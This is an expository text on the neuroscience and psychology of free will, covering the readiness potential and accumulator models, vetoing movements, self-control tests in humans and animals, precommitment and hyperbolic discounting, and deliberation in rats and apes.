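For decades, most researchers took the readiness potential to show the brain planning and preparing a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that its early part mostly reflects random fluctuations. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. At each small step of time, the activity *x* changes by

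Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

The terms have the following meanings:

- *I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the experimenter expects a movement fairly soon. The researchers set it at 0.11.
- *kx* is a leak. It drains activity away, and drains more when there is more of it. They set *k* at 0.5.
- Δ*t* is the length of the step, 0.001.
- *ξ* is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of the noise, at 0.1.

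Without the noise, the activity would settle where the push and the leak cancel out, at *I*/*k* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so the push alone would never produce a movement. It only keeps the activity close enough to the threshold for noise to eventually carry it across.

This produces a gradual build-up in the average even though the model contains no decision to begin one. Similarly, if a hydrologist averages a river's water levels over the week before each flood, the average will climb towards the flood. The river may have risen just as far on many other occasions and then fallen again, but the average leaves those out, so it doesn't show that the flood became inevitable when the climb began. Averaging brain activity over the period before each movement also leaves out rises that were not followed by a movement.

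Schurger's team replicated Libet's task with 16 people and chose the model's settings to match how long the participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the early shape of their readiness potentials. The researchers then sometimes played an unpredictable click as a cue to press the button immediately. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when their brain activity is already near the threshold. In the fastest third of responses, the brain signal had been drifting in the direction of a readiness potential well before the click.

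Libet and colleagues had considered a model like this in 1983. They argued that something must still start the drift towards the threshold, so the brain would still begin the act unconsciously. But in Schurger's model the activity is always drifting and needs no trigger. Schurger and colleagues place the decision to move at the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported the urge to move at almost exactly that time, which removes the gap that made Libet's result surprising.

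The model suggests that the person chooses to take part and leaves the exact timing to chance, like the submarine captains with their dice. It doesn't show that a conscious decision causes the crossing. Schurger's team also said they had shown that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations, not that it does.

### The debate since 2012

Some later evidence suggests that the brain does prepare in a more specific way. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waited for a target to appear on a screen and could skip the wait when they chose. In other blocks, they skipped only when told to. Brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before the ones people chose, as one would expect if a consistent process came first. Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* reports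 on another study, in which Eoin Travers, Schurger and colleagues searched brain recordings for similar build-ups at other times. The results cast doubt on the idea that they happen all the time.

Other models can also fit the data. In one, activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies from trial to trial. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) note in *Probing for intentions* that this model accounts for both the shape of the readiness potential and the waiting times.

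Gavenas's team investigated whether the readiness potential reflects a conscious intention. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to stop if they heard a tone and then say whether they had been preparing to move. In an earlier study, the potential had built up before the signal when people said they had been preparing. Gavenas's team found a build-up only before tones that came too late for the student to stop. When they combined those trials with the others in which students reported preparing, they reproduced the earlier result. The early part of the readiness potential therefore probably doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention, although their modelling suggests that people can sometimes sense the accumulating activity when asked about it.

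Two 2026 studies extended this work. In one, *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared free choices between two options with choices in which only one was available. They recorded brain activity in 49 adults, looking for the signals of evidence accumulation and motor preparation that researchers had found when people judge what they see. The study at least moves the research from when people act to what they choose.

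The other study shows that data selected around a movement can mislead. Researchers had reported that the readiness potential varies with breathing. Schurger (2026), in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, found that the potential and the breathing cycle both line up with the moment of movement, which makes them appear linked even in simulated data where they are not. The apparent link disappeared when he grouped the trials by the phase of breathing at which people moved.

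Even if the accumulator model is right, it explains only part of what people do when they decide. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, published in November 2026, objects that accumulation describes at best how an agent selects among its options, and does not explain where those options come from.

### Crayfish and rats

Other animals also show a build-up before they move. In 2010 Katsushi Kagaya and Masakazu Takahata reported recordings from nerve fibres that carry signals down from the brains of crayfish. Some fibres became active more than a second before the animal started walking on its own. They stayed inactive when the researchers touched it to make it walk, so the activity was not simply part of walking. The researchers called the early activity a "readiness discharge".

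Masayoshi Murakami and colleagues (2014) studied how rats decide when to give up waiting. A rat put its nose into a port and waited for a tone that came after an unpredictable delay. It got a large drink of water if it waited for the tone and a small one if it left early. In a region at the front of the brain that helps to control movement, some neurons fired faster and faster until they reached a fixed level, and then the rat left. Their firing rate rose more steeply on trials when the rat left sooner. The activity of other neurons varied from trial to trial in a way that partly predicted how long the rat would wait. Murakami's team interpreted these other neurons as the input to an accumulator and the first group as its output.

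The readiness potential does not easily separate people from other animals, because crayfish and rats show similar build-ups. An early build-up may show that the brain has already decided, or it may be mostly noise on its way to a threshold, but either interpretation applies to crayfish as well as people. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the build-ups look alike because spontaneous brain activity fluctuates in similar ways across the animal kingdom, which could also explain a fly's unprompted turns.

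### Changing one's mind

Libet believed that people still had free will, because they could stop an act that their brains had begun. Students in his experiments reported that they sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. The intention came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and Lavazza says that nothing can stop the act in the last 50 milliseconds. That leaves at most 150 milliseconds for what Libet called a conscious veto.

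A decision to stop might also begin unconsciously. Lavazza cites work by Elisa Filevich and colleagues showing that brain activity precedes intentional stopping. Libet argued that a veto need not arise in the same way as an urge, because it controls the urge and is not another urge itself. This is possible, but he had no example of a veto that arose without earlier brain activity.

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can stop a movement. Players earned points for pressing a button while a light was green, but not after it turned red. A computer trained to recognise each player's readiness potential turned the light red when it detected one. Players could often still stop, so the start of a readiness potential doesn't commit anyone to moving. But if the light changed less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, players couldn't prevent the movement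 and could at best break it off before completing the press.

This "point of no return" comes at about the time when Libet's students reported wanting to move, which seems to leave no room for a conscious veto. But the experiment measures how late the players could respond to a red light. A veto from within might work later, because someone who changes her mind doesn't have to see a light first.

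### The stop-signal task

Psychologists measure stopping more precisely with the stop-signal task. A person presses a key as fast as possible whenever an arrow appears. On some trials a tone follows the arrow, and the person must try not to press. The later the tone comes, the harder it is to stop.

How long a person takes to stop can't be measured directly, because a successful stop produces no response. Gordon Logan and William Cowan solved this problem in 1984 with a race model. In the model, the arrow starts a process that leads to a press, the tone starts another that leads to stopping, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does. The model assumes that the tone doesn't change the speed of the process that leads to a press.

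In an invented example, a woman fails to stop on 40 per cent of trials in which the tone sounds 200 milliseconds after the arrow. On trials without a tone, her fastest 40 per cent of presses come within 420 milliseconds of the arrow. According to the model, those presses would occur before the stopping process finished, so the stopping process must finish 420 milliseconds after the arrow. It started when the tone sounded, so her stopping time is 420 − 200, or 220 milliseconds.

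The model predicts that if the tone comes at 250 milliseconds, stopping should finish at 470. If 60 per cent of her ordinary presses are faster than 470 milliseconds, she should fail to stop on about 60 per cent of trials.

Monkeys can do a version of this task with their eyes. In 1995 Doug Hanes and Jeffrey Schall reported training rhesus monkeys to look at a target when it appeared, but to keep looking at the centre of the screen if a spot reappeared there. The race model fitted the results, and the monkeys needed about 100 milliseconds to stop. People doing similar tasks usually take slightly longer. Hanes, Schall and a colleague later recorded from neurons that help to trigger eye movements. When a monkey stopped in time, these neurons began to fire less just before the end of its estimated stopping time.

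Rats can also stop an action they have started. In 2003 Dawn Eagle and Trevor Robbins found that damage to part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, made rats slower to stop. In 2013 Robert Schmidt and colleagues found signs in rats' brains of a race between the signals to move and to stop. One group of neurons responded quickly to the stop signal whether or not the rat managed to stop. A group further along the pathway responded only when the rat stopped, apparently because on the other trials the signal to move had arrived first.

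If being able to stop an act one has begun is enough for free will, monkeys and rats have it. A defender of human uniqueness could argue that these animals stop because of a signal, whereas Libet's students stopped by themselves. This difference is hard to test, because an experimenter can ask people whether they suppressed an urge but can't easily tell an animal that suppressed one from an animal that never had it. Kagaya and Takahata found nerve fibres in crayfish that seemed to cancel the effect of the readiness discharge, and called them "veto" units, though nobody knows whether a crayfish experiences anything when they fire.

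### Reporting a decision

Libet's students had to follow instructions, read a dial and say afterwards where the spot had been. A monkey could probably learn to point to where the spot was when it felt a pulse on its hand, because the experimenter would know when the pulse came and could reward correct answers. Nobody could train it to report its intentions this way, because the experimenter has no independent record of when an intention occurred. People don't need this training, because an experimenter can tell them what to look for.

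A definition that requires a reported decision before the act would exclude every other animal, as far as anyone knows. But being able to report a decision is different from being in control. Lavazza describes patients with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, who did Libet's task and became aware of deciding to move only at about the time they moved. They could still start a movement without a cue, so it would be odd to say the damage had taken away their free will just because their awareness came late.

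People also sometimes report decisions they didn't make. Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass asked participants to press a button as soon as a letter appeared. On some trials, a second signal meant they could choose whether to press. Participants sometimes said afterwards that they had decided to press, although their reaction times suggested that they had been too slow to stop.

*Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) suggests why people's reports of when they decided can be so unreliable. Rolls thinks that automatic systems, which people share with other mammals, make many simple decisions, and that the conscious system comments on them afterwards. He expects the reported time of a decision to match the real one much more closely when people reason through a plan in several steps, and he proposed testing this with a version of Libet's task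 that requires reasoning. Such a test would be closer to the decisions for which people praise and blame each other, but it would no longer test who can start or stop a movement, because the decision would depend on reasoning.

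## Self-control and binding oneself in advance

Psychologists define self-control as the ability to override an impulse or habit for the sake of a longer-term goal. Someone who has quit smoking may have to refuse cigarettes for years, whereas stopping a key press takes a fraction of a second. Self-control seems closer to what people want from free will than choosing when to flick a wrist does, and psychologists already have many ways to measure it.

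### A score for free will

Lavazza and Inglese (2015), in *Operationalizing and Measuring (a Kind of) Free Will (and Responsibility)*, proposed combining some of these measures into a free will score, which they hoped would make courts less dependent on psychiatrists' subjective judgements about defendants. They treat free will as a capacity, a stock of general skills that a person can use without consciously supervising every step. For example, a driver who brakes for a child without thinking still has this kind of control.

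Psychologists call most of these skills executive functions. They include planning, keeping information in mind, holding back inappropriate responses and changing strategy when circumstances change. Clinicians already test them in patients, and Lavazza and Inglese chose eight standard tests and three optional ones.

One test of self-control is the Stroop test. A person reads out 30 colour words printed in black, names the colours of 30 dots, and then names the ink colour of 30 colour words printed in the wrong colour. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic that most people slow down and make more mistakes on this last part.

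In the Wisconsin card sorting test, a person matches cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of the symbols on them. The tester says only whether each match is right. Once the person has worked out that they should match by colour, the tester switches the rule to shape without warning. People with damage to the front of the brain often go on matching by colour, even though the tester keeps telling them they are wrong.

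In the go/no-go test, people have to respond quickly to a green signal and not respond to a red one. The signal is green 80 per cent of the time, so they get into the habit of responding. On red they only have to avoid starting a response, whereas in the stop-signal task they have to cancel one they have already begun.

Other tests in the set involve completing patterns, moving beads between pegs, repeating digits backwards and explaining proverbs. One optional test is a gambling game with four decks of cards, in which players must learn to avoid the decks that lose money in the long run.

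The tester adjusts each test result for age and education and converts it to a score from 0 to 4. A 0 is below the cut-off for normal performance, and a 4 is average or better. Someone who gets mostly 4s can handle decisions at least as well as most people, while someone who gets mostly 0s can't handle them. Lavazza and Inglese call the result the Decisional Quotient, by analogy with IQ.

They acknowledge that the tests measure what a person can generally do in a quiet room, while a court has to judge the person's state at the moment of the crime. They also note that the index doesn't cover every mental illness that the law recognises, and that defendants might fake their answers. Lavazza adds that any single number will miss much of what people mean by free will. For example, the man with a phobia of red sweets might score 4 on every test and still be unable to take a red sweet.

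Alvaro Dias (2016) objected in a commentary that the index might measure nothing new. Psychologists have studied executive control for decades, and Alfred Binet was already discussing similar abilities when he developed the first intelligence tests. If free will is just these skills, calling them free will adds no new predictions. Lavazza could reply that he aims to make a vague term measurable. But he would then need to show that people with higher scores deserve more blame for what they do, not just that they are better at tests.

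### Testing a macaque or a mouse

Lavazza himself applies his idea to animals. He describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed a particular type of nerve cell in the striatum. The animals then stuck to a rule that had stopped working and explored less for a new one. He suggests that we can regard such animals as "less free", which implies that healthy animals have some freedom.

Several of the tests have animal versions. *Automation at the service of the study of executive functions* (Zoratto, Pisa and colleagues, 2023) describes a rodent equivalent of the Wisconsin test, in which a mouse digs for food in one of two bowls. The bowls differ in smell, texture and the material that fills them. The mouse might first learn that the food is always in the bowl with a certain smell, then that it has moved to the bowl with the other smell, and eventually that its location depends on the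 filling instead. The mouse learns that it chose correctly by finding food, whereas a person hears the tester say "right". All 42 mice that took this version completed it.

Macaques can do a task closer to the original. In 2002 Kiyoshi Nakahara and colleagues reported that macaques had learned to match pictures by colour or shape and to switch when the rule changed. Part of the frontal lobe became active in both monkeys and people when they switched.

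The go/no-go test is also easy to adapt. *Brain and Cognition for Addiction Medicine* describes a lever version in which an animal can earn food by pressing when a light signals it, and has to hold back at other times.

In 1994 David Washburn tested macaques that had learned the relative values of numerals. They had to choose whichever of two groups contained more characters, and they were slower when the characters were numerals and the smaller group contained the higher ones. People are similarly slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. Xinjian Jiang and colleagues reported in 2018 that macaques could also learn to touch a sequence of locations in reverse order, a task roughly equivalent to repeating digits backwards, though preschool children learned it much faster.

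Macaques can't take tests that require speech, such as explaining a proverb, and they can't be told how to do other tests. A person asked to name an ink color can start immediately, but a monkey may need months of rewarded practice, and by then the experimenter is partly measuring a habit.

Results also depend heavily on the equipment. When Zoratto's team gave mice an automated version of the bowl task, in which they poked their noses into holes instead of digging, the mice in one experiment needed an average of 86 trials per stage instead of 11, and eight of them never finished. *Avian Emotions* reports a similar effect in pigeons that had to space out their responses to earn food. A required wait of only 14 seconds disrupted their pecking, but they could manage waits of up to 35 seconds when they pressed a pedal with a foot. Pigeons normally peck at food, so pecking is probably harder for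 them to hold back. If a pigeon's self-control depends this much on whether it uses its beak or its foot, any comparison with a person is very rough.

A deeper problem is that the index can't show whether people are freer than macaques until someone chooses a reference group, because a score of 4 means average or better for that group. If the group is human, a macaque will get 0 on the proverbs and probably on much else, but if the group is macaques, an average macaque gets 4.

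Keeping the verbal tests would exclude every other animal, but it would also count against a woman who lost her speech in a stroke and could still run her own life. If the verbal tests are dropped, macaques can pass at least simple versions of most of the remaining tests, apart from those on planning.

### Waiting for something better

In a 2014 paper, Evan MacLean and colleagues compared self-control in 36 species, including apes, monkeys, dogs, elephants, rodents and birds. In one task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in through an open end. The researchers then replaced it with a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to reach through the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In another task, the researchers hid food in the same container several times, then moved it to a different one while the animal watched. The animal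 had to resist looking in the first container.

Species with larger brains generally did better, and great apes were among the best. But in 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, whose brains are far smaller, did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task. Both tasks take only seconds and don't require an animal to wait.

Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) tested whether six cuttlefish would wait for better food. Each could see a piece of prawn behind one transparent door and a live shrimp, which it preferred, behind another. It could take the prawn immediately, but the door to the shrimp opened only after a delay, and the researchers removed the shrimp if the cuttlefish took the prawn first. All six waited for the shrimp, and the longest delay each tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp's door never opened, they took the prawn, so they weren't just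 slow to approach food.

Other animals can wait longer. In an experiment that Valérie Dufour and colleagues published in 2007, some chimpanzees held on to a small piece of biscuit for up to eight minutes to trade it for a bigger one. A grey parrot called Griffin, which Irene Pepperberg's group had trained to understand the word "wait", sometimes waited 15 minutes for a better treat. Fifteen minutes was also the longest wait in some of Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could have one marshmallow now or two if they waited until the experimenter came back, and many of them gave in sooner.

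Human adults don't always wait longer than chimpanzees for a larger reward. In 2007 Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered both a choice between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited on 72 per cent of trials and the people on 19 per cent. The people were more patient when the reward was money. They could also buy food after the experiment, which the chimpanzees could not, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees have more self-control.

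### Self-control for living under rules

The American psychologist Roy Baumeister thinks that free will is an advanced form of control over action, which evolved because it helped people live in cultures with shared rules. In a passage that Lavazza and Inglese quote, he says that self-control lets people conform to their group's rules, while rationality lets them work out their own. He also calls free will "a sometime thing", because people are capable of self-control and rationality but often use neither.

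Social life requires restraint from other animals too. A low-ranking monkey may leave food alone when a dominant one is nearby. But this restraint often depends on who is there. In 2003 Josep Call and colleagues forbade dogs to take a piece of food and found that the dogs took it more often when the person left the room, turned away or shut their eyes.

People also behave better when they are watched, but many keep to a rule when nobody is watching. A man observing Ramadan may go without water all day even when he is alone. He and a dog that leaves a biscuit alone are both resisting something they want, and the dog may find it harder. Unlike the dog, the man has a rule that he accepts and can explain. Baumeister's account plausibly explains why people developed so much self-control, but if it identifies something unique to humans, that is more likely to be the understanding of rules than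 the ability to resist temptation.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs also proposed that self-control draws on a limited stock of energy, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. This would have given experimenters another way to measure free will. But in 2016, 23 laboratories tested the idea on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

### Why preferences reverse

Some people deal with temptation by removing it in advance, which psychologists call precommitment. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) describes people flushing cigarettes down the toilet, Christmas clubs that became popular during the Great Depression and made members save all year for their Christmas shopping, and gambling machines that require players to set a spending limit before they start. Precommitment seems odd at first, because a person who wants to save could do so without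 a club, and a person who doesn't want to save has no reason to join one.

The usual explanation is that preferences change as rewards get closer. Both people and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and a simple formula often describes how much less:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is the present value of the reward, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay before it arrives, and *k* measures how steeply the chooser discounts for delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

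Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking one gave a bird two seconds' access to food after a delay of *D* seconds. Pecking the other gave it four seconds' access after *D* + 4 seconds. The researchers varied *D* but kept the four-second gap.

If *k* is 1 per second, a plausible figure for a pigeon, the values are as follows:

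| *D*, in seconds | Smaller reward, 2/(1 + *D*) | Larger reward, 4/(5 + *D*) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | Smaller |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Smaller |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.31 | Larger |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | Larger |

The real birds behaved much like this. All six took the smaller reward when it was almost immediate and switched to the larger one at some delay between a hundredth of a second and eight seconds. When the researchers brought the smaller reward close again, four birds switched back. The other two kept choosing the larger reward, which the formula doesn't predict unless their *k* had fallen over the eleven months of the experiment.

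The reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. Suppose instead that a reward loses half its value with every second of delay, an example of what economists call exponential discounting. When the smaller reward is immediate, it is worth 2, and the larger one, four seconds away, is worth 4/16, or 0.25, so the smaller is worth eight times as much. Ten seconds earlier, both values are 1,024 times lower, but their ratio is the same. A creature that discounted exponentially would never change its mind just because time had passed, so it would have no use for precommitment.

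### Pigeons that commit themselves

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green tested whether pigeons would take advantage of the reversal. In their 1972 experiment, a pigeon could have two seconds of grain at once or four seconds after a four-second wait, and it always took the immediate grain. They then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay, one key led to the same pair of options, and the other led only to the larger reward.

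When the delay was short, the pigeons pecked the key that kept both options open and then took the smaller reward, but when it was long, they pecked the key that left them with only the larger one. The formula predicts this switch, and with *k* at 1, committing becomes the better choice once the delay is more than three seconds.

George Ainslie reported a stricter version in 1974. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a lit key, and a larger amount later if it did not. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then lit the key in a different colour beforehand, and pecking it during that earlier period prevented the temptation from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons learned to do this consistently. They stopped when the early peck no longer prevented the temptation, so they weren't pecking the key just because it was lit.

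### Guarding against oneself

A person who gives her car keys to a friend before a party expects to want them later and doesn't want to act on that desire. Rachlin and Green's pigeons might have been doing the same, but there is a simpler explanation. By the time they reliably committed themselves, they had long experience with both pecking keys. One usually led to a little food fairly soon, and the other to more food slightly later. While both outcomes were still some time away, the pigeons valued the larger one more, so they pecked the key that led to it. They could do this without predicting that they would otherwise take the smaller amount.

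Kurth-Nelson and Redish showed that a computer program can precommit in this way. Their program combines many simple learners, each discounting exponentially at a different rate. The steep discounters dominate its decisions when a reward is close but contribute almost nothing when it is further away, leaving the shallow discounters to determine the choice. The average discount curve is therefore close to a hyperbola. The program learned to avoid a choice it would have made badly, although no part of it represented its own future desires. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say it is unknown how much precommitment in people and animals depends on insight.

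The evidence is still ambiguous when the temptation stays available. In *Commitment using punishment*, Green and Rachlin (1996) let pigeons choose between two situations that both offered the smaller and the larger reward, but in one of them a long blackout followed the smaller reward. The further ahead the pigeons had to choose, the more they preferred the situation with the punishment, as if they wanted a deterrent. Sometimes they took the smaller reward anyway and sat through the blackout. That looks very human, but the pigeons could also have learned that the situation with the punishment usually ended in more food.

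To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to test a pigeon the first time it could bind itself against a particular temptation. In one box, the pigeon would learn that pecking a blue key disables whichever key lights up next. In another, it would meet a striped key that it could never resist and a spotted key that it easily ignored. The experimenter would then present the blue key just before the striped one for the first time. A pigeon that had only learned the outcomes of familiar sequences would have no reason to treat this one differently from blue followed by spotted. If it pecked the blue key straight away, and did so only before the striped key, it would probably be anticipating its own weakness.

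People can bind themselves the first time they face a temptation. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before he has ever heard the Sirens, because Circe has told him what their song will do to him. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* suggests that a student who goes to the library to write a paper is making a prior commitment, because it is harder to watch television there. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Most students set early deadlines, even though they could have handed in their work early without them. The only thing they gained was the pressure, so they probably expected to need it.

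Laboratory experiments can also distinguish binding oneself from merely planning to wait. In *Restricting Temptations*, men could see a moderately attractive erotic picture immediately or a better one after a delay. In one task, they could remove the immediate option in advance. In another, they could decide in advance to wait but were free to change their minds. The timing and pictures were equivalent in both tasks, so any advantage of the first should come from removing the immediate option. An experimenter could offer pigeons both arrangements, but would still need to look at their first choices.

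In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people who could commit themselves to waiting for a larger reward did so about half the time. They got the larger reward on an estimated 77 per cent of trials when they could commit, compared with 71 per cent when they couldn't. On fewer than 2 per cent of trials without commitment, they started to wait and then gave up, so they missed the larger reward mostly because they had chosen the smaller one at the start.

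The best evidence that an animal manages its own temptation comes from chimpanzees. In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran kept giving chimpanzees sweets until the chimpanzees started eating them. The chimpanzees held out longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach. They seem to have been distracting themselves. This is hard to explain as a simple preference for more sweets, but it falls short of precommitment because the temptation was already there.

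### Kind or degree

Humans are better than other animals at resisting temptation and waiting, but only by degree. Animal species also differ from one another. Mazur (2012), in *Effects of pre-trial response requirements on self-control choices by rats and pigeons*, notes that earlier studies found that rats discount delayed rewards less steeply than pigeons. Kurth-Nelson and Redish give an example of two people whose discount rate for money, *k*, was about 1 per day, so a hundred dollars tomorrow was worth about fifty today. That rate is high for a person, but a pigeon whose *k* is 1 per second has a rate 86,400 times higher.

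Much of this gap comes from comparing money with food. Koji Jimura and colleagues found in 2009 that when people chose between real drinks, even a delay of less than a minute made a drink less valuable to them. People can wait thirty years for a pension partly because they can eat in the meantime and because they have calendars, contracts and banks, which chimpanzees lack, so a chimpanzee can't be offered the same choice.

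Precommitment is a better candidate for a difference in kind. People can bind themselves against a desire they have never felt, because somebody has warned them about it or because they know what they are like. No experiment has shown this in another animal, although very few have tested for it. An animal that did this would have to anticipate a desire and prefer not to act on it, which is close to having second-order volitions. But this is a difference in self-knowledge more than in willpower. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model predicts that the most impulsive choosers should have the strongest preference for binding themselves, so a man who flushes his cigarettes down the toilet may have less self-control than one who can leave them in a drawer.

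## Weighing alternatives before acting

Under one kind of definition, a choice is free if the chooser represents the alternatives and compares them before acting. A smoker deciding whether to flush his cigarettes down the toilet, for example, can imagine an evening with them and an evening without them, then choose the one he prefers. He only has to think he could do either, so he can meet the definition even if determinism is true.

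Hobbes counted a horse's wavering as deliberation, but a horse could waver by reacting first to a strange figure in the road and then to the spur, with no idea of what would happen either way. The stricter definition requires the horse to anticipate both outcomes. To test this, an experimenter has to look for evidence that the animal anticipated the outcome of the option it didn't take.

### Searching for options

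In *Neurocognitive free will* (2019), the psychologist Thomas Hills defines free will as the ability to be free from one's past while acting according to one's will. The two parts seem to conflict, because a person's will comes from their past. Hills tries to reconcile them by describing how a mind searches for options.

Suppose a woman making coffee finds she has no milk. She keeps the goal of having coffee in mind and searches her memory for ways to reach it. She might think of going to the shop, and then of drinking the coffee black. Ideas come to her one at a time, partly by chance, though those that suit the situation and have come up often before are more likely. If she dislikes them all, she can make an effort to search more widely. She also imagines how each option would turn out, and holds back from acting on the first one.

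This resembles Brembs's two-stage model, but Hills thinks both stages involve conscious effort. He means mental work that deals with one thing at a time, gets worse when the person has to do something else as well, and can be described afterwards. He cites experiments in which people try to produce random sequences. Their sequences become more predictable when they also have to keep track of a changing series of letters, or when they are short of time. This is good evidence that people need attention to be unpredictable on demand, but weaker evidence that attention widens the search when someone is choosing a career.

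Hills also claims that healthy people always make the choice most consistent with their identity, because they construct that identity while deliberating. This is hard to accept, because a man who has resolved to give up drinking may think it over for an hour and then have a drink, which he regards as a betrayal of what he stands for. If his identity is whatever he chooses, every choice is consistent with it, and we learn nothing from the claim about how much control he had.

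Hills attributes much of this process to other animals. Even bacteria vary their behaviour, and some animals can keep a goal in mind without a visible reminder, as when they remember an object and later pick it out from others. He also thinks that animals explore possible futures before they decide. But he links these abilities to conscious effort only "in humans at least", which leaves open whether other animals deliberate consciously. He treats free will as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need a sharp line between species. He suggests that robots with the same abilities and access to quantum randomness would have a kind of libertarian free will.

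### Rats at a junction

The best evidence that animals explore possible futures comes from rats in mazes. Psychologists noticed in the 1930s that a rat often pauses at a junction and looks one way and then the other. They called this "vicarious trial and error", because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths without walking down them. However, a rat that is imagining the two paths looks much like one that is just sniffing at them.

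Brain recordings can help distinguish the two. A rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. By recording from many of them at once, an experimenter can work out where the rat is from the cells alone. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a choice point, the place represented by its cells moved ahead down one path and then down the other, while the rat stayed where it was.

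Later work connected these sweeps to the rat's goals. Hills describes findings that a sweep ends with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, and that this activity is proportional to the rewards the rat has had along that route. The sweeps reach further when the goal is further away. They also become less frequent as the rat learns the maze and settles on a favourite route, much as people stop thinking about how to get to work.

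*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports a faster and more regular pattern. As rats ran towards a fork, the cells switched between representing one upcoming path and the other about every eighth of a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rat approached the fork but didn't seem to directly control which path it took.

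This is strong evidence that rats represent alternatives, probably as strong as anyone could get from an animal that can't talk. The evidence that they compare the alternatives is weaker. The activity in the striatum suggests that a rat's brain evaluates each path in turn, but it could do so without those evaluations determining where the rat goes. The constant alternation may be a way of keeping track of what lies ahead, whether or not the rat has a decision to make.

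### Regret

An animal that compares alternatives may also look back at the one it rejected. Steiner and Redish (2014), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, looked for this in four rats, using a loop called Restaurant Row with four feeding places, each offering a different flavour of food. When a rat arrived at one, a tone signalled how long it would have to wait, from 1 to 30 or 45 seconds. The rat could wait or leave, but if it left, it lost that offer and could only go on to the next place.

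A rat that skips banana with a short wait and then finds a long wait for cherry has made a mistake, whereas one that meets the same long wait after a sensible decision has only been unlucky. After mistakes, the rats tended to look back towards the restaurant they had skipped. They were also more willing to accept the long wait, and they ate the food faster when it came. Science News' *Rats feel regret, experiment finds* reports that cells in two brain regions then fired as though the rat were back at the skipped restaurant. The rats did not show these signs when they had only been unlucky.

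A simpler explanation is that the rat still wanted the banana. Redish told Medical Xpress, for *Study reveals rats show regret* (2014), that activity in one brain region, the orbitofrontal cortex, represented what the rat should have done and not the food it had missed. That fits regret better than lingering appetite, though the evidence comes from only four rats. The behavioural signs are less reliable. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes a similar task in which people chose among movies or candy. After skipping a good offer, they were less likely than usual to accept a bad one, whereas the rats were more likely to.

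The definition requires a comparison before the choice. Regret comes afterward, but it may lead mice to compare their options before later choices. In *Mice learn to avoid regret*, 31 mice did a version of Restaurant Row for 70 days. At first they often accepted a bad offer and then gave up waiting. Over the weeks, they learned to spend longer deciding before accepting and to turn such offers down, even when this brought them no more food.

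### The forked tube

A rat at a fork is considering paths it can choose between. Preparing for two outcomes may be harder when something else will determine which one happens. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the reward falls out of one of the two exits. The only way to be sure of catching it is to put a hand under each exit.

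*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* explains why this is a good test. It requires hardly any language, each exit is equally likely, and using a second hand takes almost no effort, so nobody has a good reason to ignore one of the exits. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2016 results. Four-year-olds covered both exits immediately and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes mostly covered one, as if guessing where the reward would fall.

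In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in their studies used both hands to cover both exits at some point without training, but all five then went back to covering one. They would have had little reason to go back if they had understood why covering both always works.

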